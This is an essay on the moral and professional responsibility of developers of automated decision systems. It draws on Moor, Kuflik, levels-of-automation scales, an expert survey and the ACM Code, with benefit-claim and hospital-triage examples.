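# The responsibility of AI developers for what their systems are allowed to decide

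## Delegating a decision and being responsible for it

Hospitals, welfare agencies, employers, banks, courts and armed forces use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official then signs. Many are high-stakes, meaning that a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty, income or rights. Since the 1970s, philosophers who work on computer ethics have argued about how far people may hand such decisions over to machines, and about who is responsible afterwards. Part of that argument concerns the people who build the systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that designers determine in advance how an automated system should decide, but rarely see how its decisions affect people. It is an open question in professional ethics and in law whether this position gives designers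 a special responsibility, beyond that of the organisations that buy and run their systems.

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims disability benefit from a state agency. She is the affected person, because the decision is about her. The software company that wrote the program for assessing such claims is the developer. The agency, which uses the program on real cases, is the deployer. A caseworker at the agency, who checks the program's outputs and can approve or override them, is the reviewer. Delegation here means giving the program the power to settle the woman's claim, or to settle it unless a person steps in.

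A system may have more than one developer. Suppose the software company built its program on a large language model, a general-purpose text system that another company trained. The two companies know very different things. The model's maker may never have thought about disability benefit, while the software company studied the agency's rules and chose to use the model to apply them.

### Can a computer decide anything?

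A decision can be delegated only to something that can decide, and one might object that computers only calculate. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, addressed this objection early. His paper *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) distinguishes two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, deciding is just selecting a course of action, regardless of what came before, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and choosing on that basis.

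Moor argues that computers can decide in the broad sense, and not only in the narrow sense in which a tossed coin decides. His example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which searched a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a formula in which each term stood for a feature of the board. It played many games, some against itself, and adjusted the weights of the terms as it learned which features mattered. Eventually it beat a champion. The program found the available moves, evaluated them and chose one, and anybody would call that deciding if a person did it. A person could even use the same polynomial, only much more slowly. Moor does not think consciousness makes the difference either, since people pick their clothes and steer through heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

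The most important objection for responsibility is that computers never make decisions because people use them to decide. Moor answers that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person in the United States has the power at any time, through an election under the Constitution. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them.

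The company's program might sort eligible from ineligible benefit claims very well during a year of testing, while having no power over anyone. When the agency connects it to the payment system, its ability stays the same, but it can now stop a claimant's income. An agency can also connect a program that lacks this ability. People confer power, which is why Moor writes that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". Formally, the deployer confers it, but the developer has already determined what power the deployer can confer by building a product that waits for a person to approve each decision, pauses for objections, or proceeds straight to payment.

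### From supplying information to acting alone

A decision can be delegated to a machine to different degrees, and engineers have a scale for this. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes the work people still do as well as replacing some of it. They distinguished four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out.

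The benefit program might first acquire information by fetching the woman's medical reports and wage records, so the caseworker doesn't have to. It might then analyse them, scoring each claim and ranking the day's claims by how doubtful they look. At this point it has not selected a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale for that step, which the table applies to her claim.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens to the claim |
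|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The caseworker reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists full award, partial award, refusal, and a request for more medical evidence |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists partial award and refusal |
| 4 | Suggests one | The program recommends refusal |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | The refusal goes out when the caseworker clicks |
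| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out in two days unless the caseworker stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The refusal goes out and the caseworker gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | The caseworker finds out if he looks up the file |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if it decides to | The caseworker sees only the refusals that the program flags |
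| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring people | The refusal goes out and no caseworker has any part in it |

On paper, the decision passes to the program between levels 5 and 6. If the caseworker falls ill, the woman's claim waits at level 5 until somebody replaces him, but at level 6 she gets a refusal. This is because, from level 6 on, the program decides unless a person steps in.

In practice, the program can take over a good part of the decision at earlier levels. At level 3, it has already dropped the option of requesting more medical evidence, and a caseworker who does not know that the rules allow such a request will never make one. Ranking can have the same effect even when the program selects nothing, because a claim it puts at the bottom of the pile goes unpaid if staff never get that far. At level 5, the caseworker still decides in Moor's narrow sense, since he is the one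 who clicks, but the program has done nearly all of the investigating and evaluating that make up the broad sense. In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik expects computer-generated decisions to acquire a "de facto authority by default" where people have no alternative source of expert advice. So a developer who sells a program as advisory, knowing that the agency's staff will have nothing else to rely on, has not kept the decision with people simply by adding a button for them to click.

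### Several meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the refusal was a mistake. The program read an out-of-date wage record and treated the woman as employed. People can give several true answers about who is responsible, because they use "responsible" in different ways.

Causal responsibility requires the least, only that something helped to bring about the outcome. The old record, the program, the programmer who let it trust old records and the caseworker's click all helped to cause the refusal. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The caseworker had to check the file, and somebody at the software company had to test the program on stale data. Moral responsibility concerns whether blame or praise would be appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require that the person had some control over the outcome, could have known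 what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. A caseworker whose manager punishes every override at least partly fails the last condition. A programmer who had no way of learning about the stale records fails the knowledge condition, but one who could have found out and never asked is more open to blame.

Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry under the same title, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, lists three typical requirements for liability: the act caused the harm, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the kind that the fault made likely. Strict liability removes the fault requirement, so the software company might owe the woman money even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.

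Answerability is different again, because the person who is answerable for the refusal has to explain it, accept criticism for it and put it right. The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends keeping accountability distinct from liability to compensate. In the benefit case, for example, an insurer could pay the woman in full without anyone telling her what went wrong or correcting the record that will cost her the benefit again next year.

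One party's responsibility, of any of these kinds, does not reduce another's. John Ladd, another early writer on the subject, insisted that one person's responsibility does not rule out anyone else's. The company that wrote the program is therefore no less responsible because the agency has a duty to answer to the claimant. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still describes moral responsibility as a concept with varying meanings that sometimes overlaps with accountability, liability and causality.

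### What a computer can be responsible for

Kuflik divided the word more finely, because he wanted to know which parts of responsibility people can transfer to a machine. He distinguishes six senses:

1. *Causal responsibility*: being the proximate cause of something, as a hurricane is responsible for felling an oak.
2. *Functional-role responsibility*: playing a part in a working system, as the heart is responsible for pumping blood.
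3. *Moral accountability*: being a fit partner in a possibly long exchange in which one explains one's conduct, gives reasons, weighs reasons one had overlooked, and apologises and makes amends if the reasons were not good enough.
4. *Responsibility as a term of praise*: taking care over how one's behaviour affects others. Its opposite is irresponsibility, and only someone capable of moral accountability can be irresponsible.
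5. *Role-responsibility*: justifiably holding a role or task within a division of labour.
6. *Oversight responsibility*: having the job of reviewing how someone or something else performs, and of backing it up, overriding it or suspending it.

A computer can bear causal and functional-role responsibility. The benefit program caused the refusal, and it has a function in the agency just as a heart has one in a body. It might also print an account of how it reached the result, but a program of that sort cannot do the rest of what moral accountability requires (weighing the woman's objections as reasons, being sorry, making amends). Kuflik allows that a future machine might. He thinks it would be akin to racism to insist in advance that only beings of flesh and blood could do so, and he sets the matter aside. Without moral accountability, a machine cannot earn praise for behaving responsibly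 or blame for failing to.

Kuflik describes role-responsibility as a combination of functional role and moral accountability, which suggests that a computer could have only the functional role. Yet he also writes of people delegating role-responsibility to computers. He probably means that people can delegate the task to a computer but remain accountable for it.

Kuflik thinks people can never fully give up oversight responsibility. His model is a patient with a good doctor. The patient can reasonably defer to the doctor's expertise, but she stays alert and stops following his advice if he turns up drunk and rambling. Likewise, people competent to hand a role to a computer must also be prepared to review how it performs and to take the role back. Kuflik separates this background oversight from the power to step in on a single case, which he admits it may sometimes be wise to give up. The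 agency might be right to stop caseworkers from reversing individual refusals if their reversals made the results worse. It would still be wrong for the agency never to examine the refusals as a whole, or to have no way to switch the program off.

This argument fits the deployer better than the developer. Kuflik also extends it to people who design computers. He places ultimate moral responsibility on the designers and programmers because they make the fundamental decisions about which factors count and what strategy to use, and the machine merely implements them. When Moor suggested that programs can evolve beyond what anyone wrote, Kuflik replied that whoever made the program capable of evolving must still, in some sense, bear the ultimate responsibility for what follows. That reply establishes a causal link to the developer, but it does much less to show that the developer could have known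 what the program would become. A company with no access to the agency's files also cannot review the refusals.

### When delegation is irresponsible

People delegate responsibly, in Kuflik's fourth sense of the word, when they take care in doing so. The literature contains many complaints about careless delegation, which this report groups under three grounds.

One ground is that nobody has shown the system to be competent, meaning able to make this kind of decision to a stated standard. Moor holds that a computer's output should not count as justification for a decision until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. If the agency switches on an untested program, it risks other people's income, even if the program turns out to be accurate.

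Another objection to delegating a decision to a computer is that no person will answer for the result. A post on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) describes an applicant who cannot usefully blame a computer and may not know whom to petition instead. A human official can at least hear a challenge and correct an error. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but an agency can still delegate the decision if it names an official who must explain each refusal and can reverse it.

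The remaining ground is that a person ought to make the decision, however well the system performs and whoever takes responsibility for it. Philosophers disagree about this. Moor rejects several general maxims that would reserve decisions for people. Kuflik argues that some tasks lose their point when anyone or anything else does them for us, but his examples, choosing a gift and solving a crossword, are very different from deciding a stranger's benefit claim. If the agency does owe the woman a person's judgment, neither better test results nor a named official who answers for the program afterwards will meet that obligation. The developer could respect her claim to a person's judgment only by leaving that decision out of the product.

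## Why developers may owe more than other people

Everyone, including a software company that sells decision systems, has a duty not to harm others through carelessness. To show that the company owes more, we have to find something about its position that other people do not share. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) offer a starting point by distinguishing people who make decisions about a risk, people who benefit from it and people who bear it. Someone who bears a risk without any say in it depends on the decision-makers, and Douglas and colleagues hold the decision-makers responsible for what they impose on her.

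The woman who claimed disability benefit is in this position, but the principle gives a duty towards her to both the agency, which chose to use the program, and the software company, which chose how it would work. Developers may owe more because they control the design, know its faults, have users who cannot check their work, make choices that recur in thousands of cases, and earn money or hold a professional position through this work. Some of these reasons apply equally to deployers, and some apply poorly to a company that makes a general-purpose model without knowing what anyone will use it for.

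### Control over the design

Suppose a company builds a triage program for emergency departments. The program scores each patient's likelihood of having a dangerous illness and flags everyone above a threshold, so that a doctor sees them at once. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 have the illness. The company can ship the program with either of two thresholds.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
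| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 1,500 | 300 |
| Healthy patients not flagged | 8,300 | 9,500 |
| Share of patients classified correctly | 84.8% | 96.4% |

Choosing B means 40 more missed patients and 1,200 fewer false alarms. False alarms do harm too, because they use up doctors' time and keep other patients waiting. If *m* is the harm of missing an ill patient and *f* is the harm of a false alarm, the total harm is 20*m* + 1,500*f* for A and 60*m* + 300*f* for B. B is therefore better only if 40*m* is less than 1,200*f*, that is, if missing an ill patient is less than thirty times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever picks B has made that value judgement, perhaps without noticing. A programmer who picks the more accurate threshold will pick B, although it misses three times as many ill patients. A program that flagged nobody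 would be even more accurate, since it would classify 98% of patients correctly.

Developers often reply that they only supply a tool. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) quotes an IBM consultant as saying that Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked treatments for cancer patients, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". In an expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), one participant compared AI developers with knife makers. If society held the makers more responsible than the people who commit knife crimes, the participant argued, the makers would sell blunt knives and the criminals would use clubs instead. The participant added that nobody can trace a particular case of discrimination to a particular choice of training data.

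The knife comparison fits a person who uses a general-purpose model to do harm, but it fits the triage program badly, because a hospital that misses 60 patients with threshold B is using the product as the company intended. The harm can also be easy to trace, since anyone with the scores can list the 40 ill patients who fall between the two thresholds. Tracing is much harder when an error comes from the training data, but the developer can still measure how often the program errs, and for whom, before selling it.

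A more general reason to doubt that tools are neutral is that artifacts affect both the decisions people make and how they make them, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it. As with the ranked benefit claims, a doctor with a full waiting room will probably treat the 440 patients flagged under threshold B differently from the other 9,560, even if she is free to ignore the flags. Ladd thought that assuming tools are neutral makes people overlook their responsibility for choosing a technology at all.

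A developer can hand over some of its control, for example by letting each hospital set its own threshold. The hospital would then make the value judgement, and would probably make it better than the developer, since it knows how many doctors are on duty. But the developer still chooses the default setting, which busy customers may never change, and decides whether to show the trade-off as numbers of patients or as an unexplained dial. It also built the score, which the hospital usually can't rebuild.

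The maker of a general-purpose model controls the training data, the model's general behaviour and the uses that its terms allow, but it does not set the triage threshold. On this ground, it owes less for the threshold than the company that built the triage program, and more for faults that every product built on the model will share. Douglas and colleagues point out that developers have less control over a system that learns from data than over one whose rules they wrote themselves, because they cannot predict its output. This is an important limit on their blame for a particular error, but less of an excuse for releasing the system. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues that if nobody can fairly be held responsible for a released system, that is because people decided to trust a learning algorithm and to do without practices that assign responsibility.

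### Knowledge of its faults

Smith and colleagues use two of the usual conditions for blame, voluntary action and foreseeable consequences. They think developers meet the first more clearly than clinicians do. Nobody forces a company to make medical software, but a doctor's hospital may have paid for the system on official advice, an insurer may expect her to use it, and a patient may ask her to.

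Smith and colleagues discuss foreseeability using the example of a system that Caruana and other researchers described in 2015 and no hospital ever used. It estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home. Hospitals normally send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment works so well that these patients die less often than others with pneumonia, so the system learned that asthma lowers the risk. A hospital that followed it might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. Smith and colleagues would hold the developer and the clinician jointly responsible for such a mistake.

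A doctor should know that asthmatics with pneumonia need urgent care, but she cannot know that the program has learned the opposite unless somebody tells her. Developers can examine the training data and run thousands of test cases, so they have a duty to look for faults like this and report them. In a 1996 article on expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice, Cass proposed a similar duty for the specialists who contribute their knowledge. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she expected them to state the limits of their expertise and of the system, anticipate how users might misunderstand the system, and refuse to take part if the problems were too great.

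Deployers know the setting in which a system is used, and this gives them a duty of their own. The benefits agency knows how old its wage records are, and the hospital knows how it treats asthmatics. But the pneumonia fault becomes visible only when someone combines what the hospital knows about treatment with what the developer knows about the data. A developer who leaves the setting to the deployer therefore leaves out half of the inquiry. Johnson and Mulvey, whose work the same encyclopedia entry summarises, propose treating the designer as a fiduciary, an expert whom a client consults in order to decide better and who shares the decision with the client instead of just filling an order.

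A duty based on knowledge could give companies a reason not to investigate their systems' risks. A company that does investigate creates a record of what it foresaw, and Smith and colleagues accept that this could expose it to blame later. They propose asking what a reasonable and diligent developer would have foreseen. Under that standard, ignorance doesn't excuse a company that never tested the program on asthmatics if a careful competitor would have done so.

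The maker of a general-purpose model cannot test it on the patients of a hospital it has never heard of. But it can learn about faults that appear in many settings, such as a tendency to state falsehoods confidently, and it can foresee that someone will use the model in medicine. This supports a duty to publish those faults and warn against uses for which they would be dangerous, but not blame for an error that only the hospital's own records could have revealed. The maker has much less of an excuse if it advertises the model to hospitals.

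### Users who cannot check

Smith and colleagues base most of their argument on the clinician's position. Companies sell a medical system by saying it can process more information than a doctor and reach conclusions she would miss. They also tell her that it makes mistakes and that she must check what it recommends. If the system cannot explain its reasoning, she has no good way to check the advice. She may harm the patient by following bad advice or rejecting good advice, and either way she looks at fault.

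Smith and colleagues do not think a warning can transfer all responsibility to users. The developer can foresee that the system will sometimes give harmful advice and that a competent clinician will sometimes accept it, so the developer shares responsibility for the result. The clinician keeps her share, and may bear all the blame if she follows glaringly dangerous advice. Smith and colleagues do not want developers to wait until their systems are free of errors, since nobody holds clinicians to that standard. They concede that their argument would have "less bite" against a system that users could really understand, though they doubt that complex systems will ever be like that.

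A hospital can check a program it does not understand by counting the program's mistakes, although the argument assumes that a user checks only one output at a time. Counting mistakes is more informative for a large hospital than for a small one. In the triage example, a department that sees 1,000 patients would expect 20 to have the illness. Threshold A would miss about two of them and threshold B about six, and chance could easily produce that difference. The developer can pool results from all its customers and see the pattern much sooner, so it owes small deployers more than it owes a national health service with its own statisticians.

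Patients also rely on hospitals they cannot check, so deployers owe the same kind of duty to the people they serve. Application developers rely in turn on the companies that supply their components. One participant in the survey by Saeri and colleagues said that many specialised developers just turn on the bias detection in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and trust that it works. This makes the supplier responsible for a safeguard in products it has never seen. The same reasoning applies to the maker of a general-purpose model whose customers cannot inspect its training data.

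### Repetition, profit and professional role

A doctor with a bad rule of thumb harms only her own patients, and the doctor in the next room may have a better one. A company that sells threshold B to fifty hospitals, each with 10,000 patients, applies one choice to 500,000 people and misses 2,000 more ill patients than it would have with A. Repetition raises the stakes of that choice, though it does not create a duty where none existed. It also makes precautions inexpensive per patient, because the company can spread the cost of an extra month of testing over all 500,000.

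The repetition of a single choice across many cases separates developers from individual doctors more than from large deployers. A welfare agency that runs a program on every claim in the country repeats the developer's choice just as often. This reason for holding developers more responsible is unusually strong for makers of general-purpose models, because thousands of products may inherit one fault. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards in the model itself can reduce many risks at once.

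A company's profit from its system is a better reason for making it pay compensation than for thinking that it alone must take care. Smith and colleagues worry that a company that never pays for its system's errors has no incentive to make the system safer than customers demand. It also seems unfair for the company to collect the gains while patients and clinicians bear the losses. But hospitals and agencies also gain when they save on staff. And if a volunteer wrote the triage program and gave it away, the choice of B would harm patients just as much.

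Professional role is a reason to hold the volunteer responsible too, at least if he is a computing professional, because the Association for Computing Machinery's code describes such people as in a position of trust. Smith and colleagues argue that companies that set out to influence clinical decisions have chosen to enter the same field as clinicians, and should accept the same duty of care to patients. Regulators can strike clinicians off the register for breaking that duty, but no comparable body supervises the companies. This argument supports giving developers the same duty as clinicians, but not a greater one.

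These grounds show that developers have different duties from deployers, not that developers always bear more responsibility. Only the developer can change how the score works, examine the training data or compare errors across all customers, so these duties are special to it. The agency has special duties too, such as keeping its records current and answering the claimant's letters.

### Responsibility before anything goes wrong

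People usually ask who is responsible after some harm, when they want someone to blame. Ladd and the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn called this negative responsibility and considered it too narrow. They recommended positive responsibility, which means finding out and carrying out the duties that come with one's role or relationships. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gotterbarn objected to a "malpractice model" that looks for one guilty person, since groups make complex software and each member can usually point to another. The programmer blames the hospital's specification, the hospital blames the program, and nobody corrects the threshold.

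Positive responsibility starts before release. At the triage company, it would require somebody to ask doctors how false alarms affect them, show the hospital both thresholds, and keep counting missed patients after the sale. Ladd argued that responsibility can be indirect and remote, so a programmer who never meets a patient may still have it. Gotterbarn objected to the word "bug" because it discourages programmers from seeing an error as their own.

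One difficulty is that this duty demands a lot. Gotterbarn wanted developers not only to avoid direct harm but to try to maximise the benefits for everyone their products affect. Few people expect that of a bridge builder, and a developer who accepted the duty still would not know how to weigh 40 missed patients against 1,200 false alarms. Another difficulty is that people easily neglect a duty if nothing happens when they fail in it. Ladd recognised part of this problem when he warned that a team which accepts collective responsibility may not improve its practice unless it also investigates what went wrong. Blame therefore still has a role, as a consequence of neglecting an existing duty.

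Some computing professionals have tried to write this kind of responsibility down. In Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, the project goes back to a workshop in March 2010, where philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers started work on a short statement. About fifty people helped to write it. The following year Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in a paper also called *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, printed version 27, which has five rules. In shortened form, they are:

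1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with each other and with people who knowingly use it as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the artifact together with the people, customs and laws around it.
2. This shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". A person's responsibility does not shrink because more people become involved, and it includes answering for the artifact's effects after deployment, as far as that person could reasonably foresee them.
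3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
4. People can design, develop, deploy or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to take the surrounding sociotechnical system into account.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the surrounding system.

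The second rule is the most important one for developers in large teams. If responsibility were a fixed amount divided among people, each of ten engineers who could have spotted the asthma fault would have a tenth of the reason to look for it, and hiring more engineers would make each less obliged to be careful. Under the fourth rule, developers can't excuse themselves by saying that the hospital knows its own setting, since a reasonable effort would at least include asking the hospital about it.

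The rules are less helpful on who owes more, because they give designers, developers and deployers the same responsibility. Grodzinsky and colleagues interpret them as implying that developers owe users a special duty of care, because the less people know about whom or what they trust, the more risk they take. They also find it ironic that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even for a product's intended use.

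Developers of general-purpose models cannot reasonably foresee every use. Grodzinsky and colleagues suggest that a user who wants to use a system for an unintended purpose should first consult its creator. A hospital that wants to try an emergency triage program on its maternity ward can call the developer. But a language model may have millions of users and no intended purpose specific enough to show which uses are unintended. Consultation would have to take another form, such as published limits for whole classes of use.

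### If another company would build it anyway

A developer may accept these duties and still think it makes no difference whether he observes them, because if his company spends another year on testing, a competitor will sell its own program to the same hospitals. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem, in which a company that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while society gets most of the benefit.

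If it were a valid excuse that a competitor would have sold the product anyway, no company would be responsible for a harmful product that all of them sold, because every company in the market could use it. The excuse also depends on the products being interchangeable. A competitor may well sell a triage program, but if it would have used threshold B and this company sells one with threshold A, 40 more ill patients out of every 10,000 get a doctor's attention in time. Grodzinsky and colleagues cite Joseph Weizenbaum and Bill Joy, who both argued that developers can choose what research they pursue and what artifacts they make. A rival's likely behaviour does not remove that choice, just as an accountant who falsifies a client's books cannot defend himself by saying that the client would have found someone else.

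The argument does show that one company may achieve little by being careful on its own. This is a reason for rules that bind all competitors, and it may affect whether a developer does more good by leaving a project or by improving it from inside.

### What a panel of experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked AI experts who is responsible for dealing with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to cyberattacks, and experts rated only those in which they claimed expertise.

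For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. So did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study calls governance actors. Deployers received moderate to high ratings on many risks. People affected by AI decisions received 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. One expert gave both general-purpose and specialised developers a high rating because they decide the design and critical parameters such as default settings, which is again an argument based on control.

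These ratings may seem to conflict with the weaker case against general-purpose developers in the triage example. The choice of risks probably explains part of the difference. Many of them, such as dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons, arise from the model itself, and a hospital or a welfare agency can do little about them. But the high ratings extend to nearly the whole list, so this cannot be the full explanation. The experts may also have given more weight to acting early and in one place. One of them compared AI developers to social media platforms, calling the platforms the best place to intervene against misinformation even though individuals choose to share it.

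The ratings are harder to interpret because Saeri and colleagues combined three things in one responsibility score: whether an actor ought to lead efforts against a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it contributes to the harm. A rating of 5 could come from an expert who thinks developers have the strongest obligation, or from one who only thinks they have the best engineers. The ratings also depend on who was sampled. Some experts nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. The study did not specifically recruit benefit claimants or patients, who might have had views on what they are owed and by whom.

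Even a perfect sample could not settle the moral question. Saeri and colleagues say that more data would not resolve disagreement about responsibility, because it is largely normative and depends on how much weight one gives to close and distant causes. If every expert gave developers a 5, one could still ask for their reasons, and their agreement would not make the argument that developers only supply a tool any better or worse. The experts' opinions are better evidence on the factual parts of the problem, such as whether hospitals can find a model's faults themselves.

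## What professional codes ask of those who build the systems

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), now the world's largest computing society, adopted a written code of ethics for computing professionals in 1972, replaced it in 1992, and updated the new version in 2018. The present Code has 25 principles, each a short statement, usually followed by a few paragraphs of guidance. Several of them together give developers a good deal of direction on how to delegate decisions to machines, though none is specifically about that.

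The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (2018) applies to all computing professionals, including students, teachers and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". It therefore covers both the programmers who wrote the disability benefit program and the agency technical staff who connected it to the payment system.

### The principles that bear on delegation

Principle 1.2 is to avoid harm, including harm that people do unintentionally while carrying out their assigned duties. Those responsible for unintended harm must undo or reduce it as far as they can. After the program refused the woman's claim because of an old wage record, the software company would have to correct the program and also help the agency find the people already refused by mistake. Under the same principle, professionals should report any sign of a risk of harm, and consider reporting it above their leaders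 if the leaders do nothing. They should check the facts first, since a careless report can do harm too.

When a system is meant to do harm, as a weapon is, the people responsible must make sure that the harm is ethically justified and keep all other harm to a minimum. The ACM's booklet has a classroom exercise about Pat, who is writing the guidance system for a bomb. Pat thinks the targeting need not be very accurate, because the bomb destroys everything in an area 1,000 metres across. Students have to search the Code for the people and principles Pat has left out.

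Under principle 1.3, a professional should disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". The software company clearly has to tell the agency that its program relies on wage records without checking their age. It is less clear whether the company also has to tell claimants, because the Code does not define the appropriate parties and the company has a contract only with the agency.

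Under Principle 1.4, on fairness, even a careful decision process must give people some way to have their grievances put right. Good test results therefore don't justify leaving out an appeal. An agency official has to hear the appeal, but can do little unless the developer built the program to record the data behind each refusal.

The phrase "special responsibility" comes from principle 2.5 of the ACM code. The ACM reasons that because computing professionals are in a position of trust, they owe objective, credible evaluations to employers, employees, clients, users and the public. This is narrower than a special responsibility for what the system later decides. A developer who tests the benefit program honestly, finds it poor and tells everyone concerned has met the responsibility in principle 2.5, even if the agency buys the program anyway.

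The guidance to 2.5 also calls for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people must reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, "or it should not be deployed". This is the closest the Code comes to banning delegation, and it depends on predictability more than accuracy. It would allow a program with fixed rules and a known error rate of 5%, but not a more accurate program that keeps learning from caseworkers' clicks, unless someone keeps checking it. The guidance does not assign the checking to anyone. If the company has lost access to the program after the sale and the agency has no statisticians, the agency should not be running it under this rule.

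Principle 2.6 requires professionals to work only within their competence. A programmer assigned to a system that decides disability benefit claims must tell his employer if he doesn't know disability law. The employer can then give him time to learn, find someone else or drop the project. The programmer should also judge whether the work is feasible and advisable, and his ethical judgement is "the final guide" in deciding whether to take part. The Code therefore allows him to ask whether a program should decide benefit claims at all, but it provides no test for answering that question.

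Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Leaders of the organizations that make these systems have an added responsibility to be good stewards, which includes monitoring how society uses the systems and ensuring that fair access is possible. If no suitable standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to see that somebody develops one. Of all the principles, this one best fits the maker of a general-purpose model. The maker's duties grow when benefit agencies start to rely on its model, and it can find out that they have.

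The Code covers two of the grounds for calling delegation irresponsible. Releasing a program that nobody has properly evaluated breaches principle 2.5, and leaving claimants with nobody to complain to breaches principle 1.4. The Code gives much less support to the view that a person ought to make the decision however good the program is. Someone who holds that view could cite the general language about autonomy in 1.1 or dignity in 2.1, but no principle reserves any decision for people.

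### A filter that learned from its users

One of the booklet's fictional cases applies the Code to automated decisions. American law requires public schools and libraries to block internet material that is harmful to minors. Blocker Plus is a filter that does this, and parents also use it at home. Its makers found it hard to keep their list of blocked pages up to date by hand, so they used feedback from home and library users to train a model to classify pages. They were pleased with the early results, put the model into the live product and let it keep learning from feedback.

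Later the development team looked through some complaints and found that the filter was blocking more and more pages about gay and lesbian marriage, vaccination and climate change, topics the law does not cover. Activist groups seemed to have used the feedback feature to train the model to treat these pages as inappropriate.

The ACM does not object to the filter itself, since it serves a legal purpose and libraries must switch it off for adults who ask. Its criticisms concern how the filter learns. Under 2.5, machine learning required extraordinary care, and under 2.9, the principle on security, the makers should have protected the feedback feature against deliberate misuse. The filter did harm by suppressing information of public interest and discriminated by sexual orientation, which raises concerns under 1.2 and 1.4. Because schools and libraries had come to depend on it, the makers had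 added duties under 3.7 and must correct the fault.

The filter might have passed every test on the day of its release. Its makers gave it the power to block pages, and strangers later changed how it used that power. Frequent reassessment could have been as simple as having someone read a sample of the newly blocked pages every week. That person would probably have noticed the vaccination pages long before the complaints piled up.

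The analysis is weaker on who should have done what. It uses "Blocker Plus" throughout for both the product and the company, and never identifies who approved the live learning or whose job it was to read complaints. The ACM wrote the Code for individual professionals, but someone on that team would learn from the case only that the company had fallen short.

### What changed between 1992 and 2018

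The task force that revised the Code published three drafts in Communications of the ACM and asked for comments on each. *Making a Positive Impact*, published alongside the first draft, explains why the task force began the revision. In 1992 most computers sat in one place and printed bills or controlled a few well-defined processes. By the time of the revision, computers were deciding who faced an audit and who got a heart transplant, and many of the questions reaching the ACM's ethics committee concerned artificial intelligence. The task force also noticed that many developers had less individual control over what a project would do.

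The first draft added two clauses. One made the public good a central concern and gave it priority when principles conflict. The other became 3.7, on infrastructure. The main sentence of 2.5 is older. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (Wright, 2007) quotes it from the 1992 Code in the same words the ACM uses now.

The sentences on machine learning were added late, and the task force at first resisted them. When members asked for principles on artificial intelligence, the task force answered that these did not belong in a code for the whole profession and that people could work them out from the general principles, according to Communications of the ACM's article on the second draft. Principle 2.5, for example, implied that anyone working on AI should analyse the possible future effects of code that changes itself. The task force preferred to put specific advice in separate materials, which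 are easier to revise.

The third draft, which appeared with *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM, moved some way towards the critics. It asked for extraordinary care with "self-changing systems" and introduced the rule about reassessing or not deploying. The final version replaced "self-changing systems" with "machine learning systems", which names a technology. The new term also covers more, because most companies freeze a model after training it and then sell it. A frozen model does not change itself, but it is still a machine learning system.

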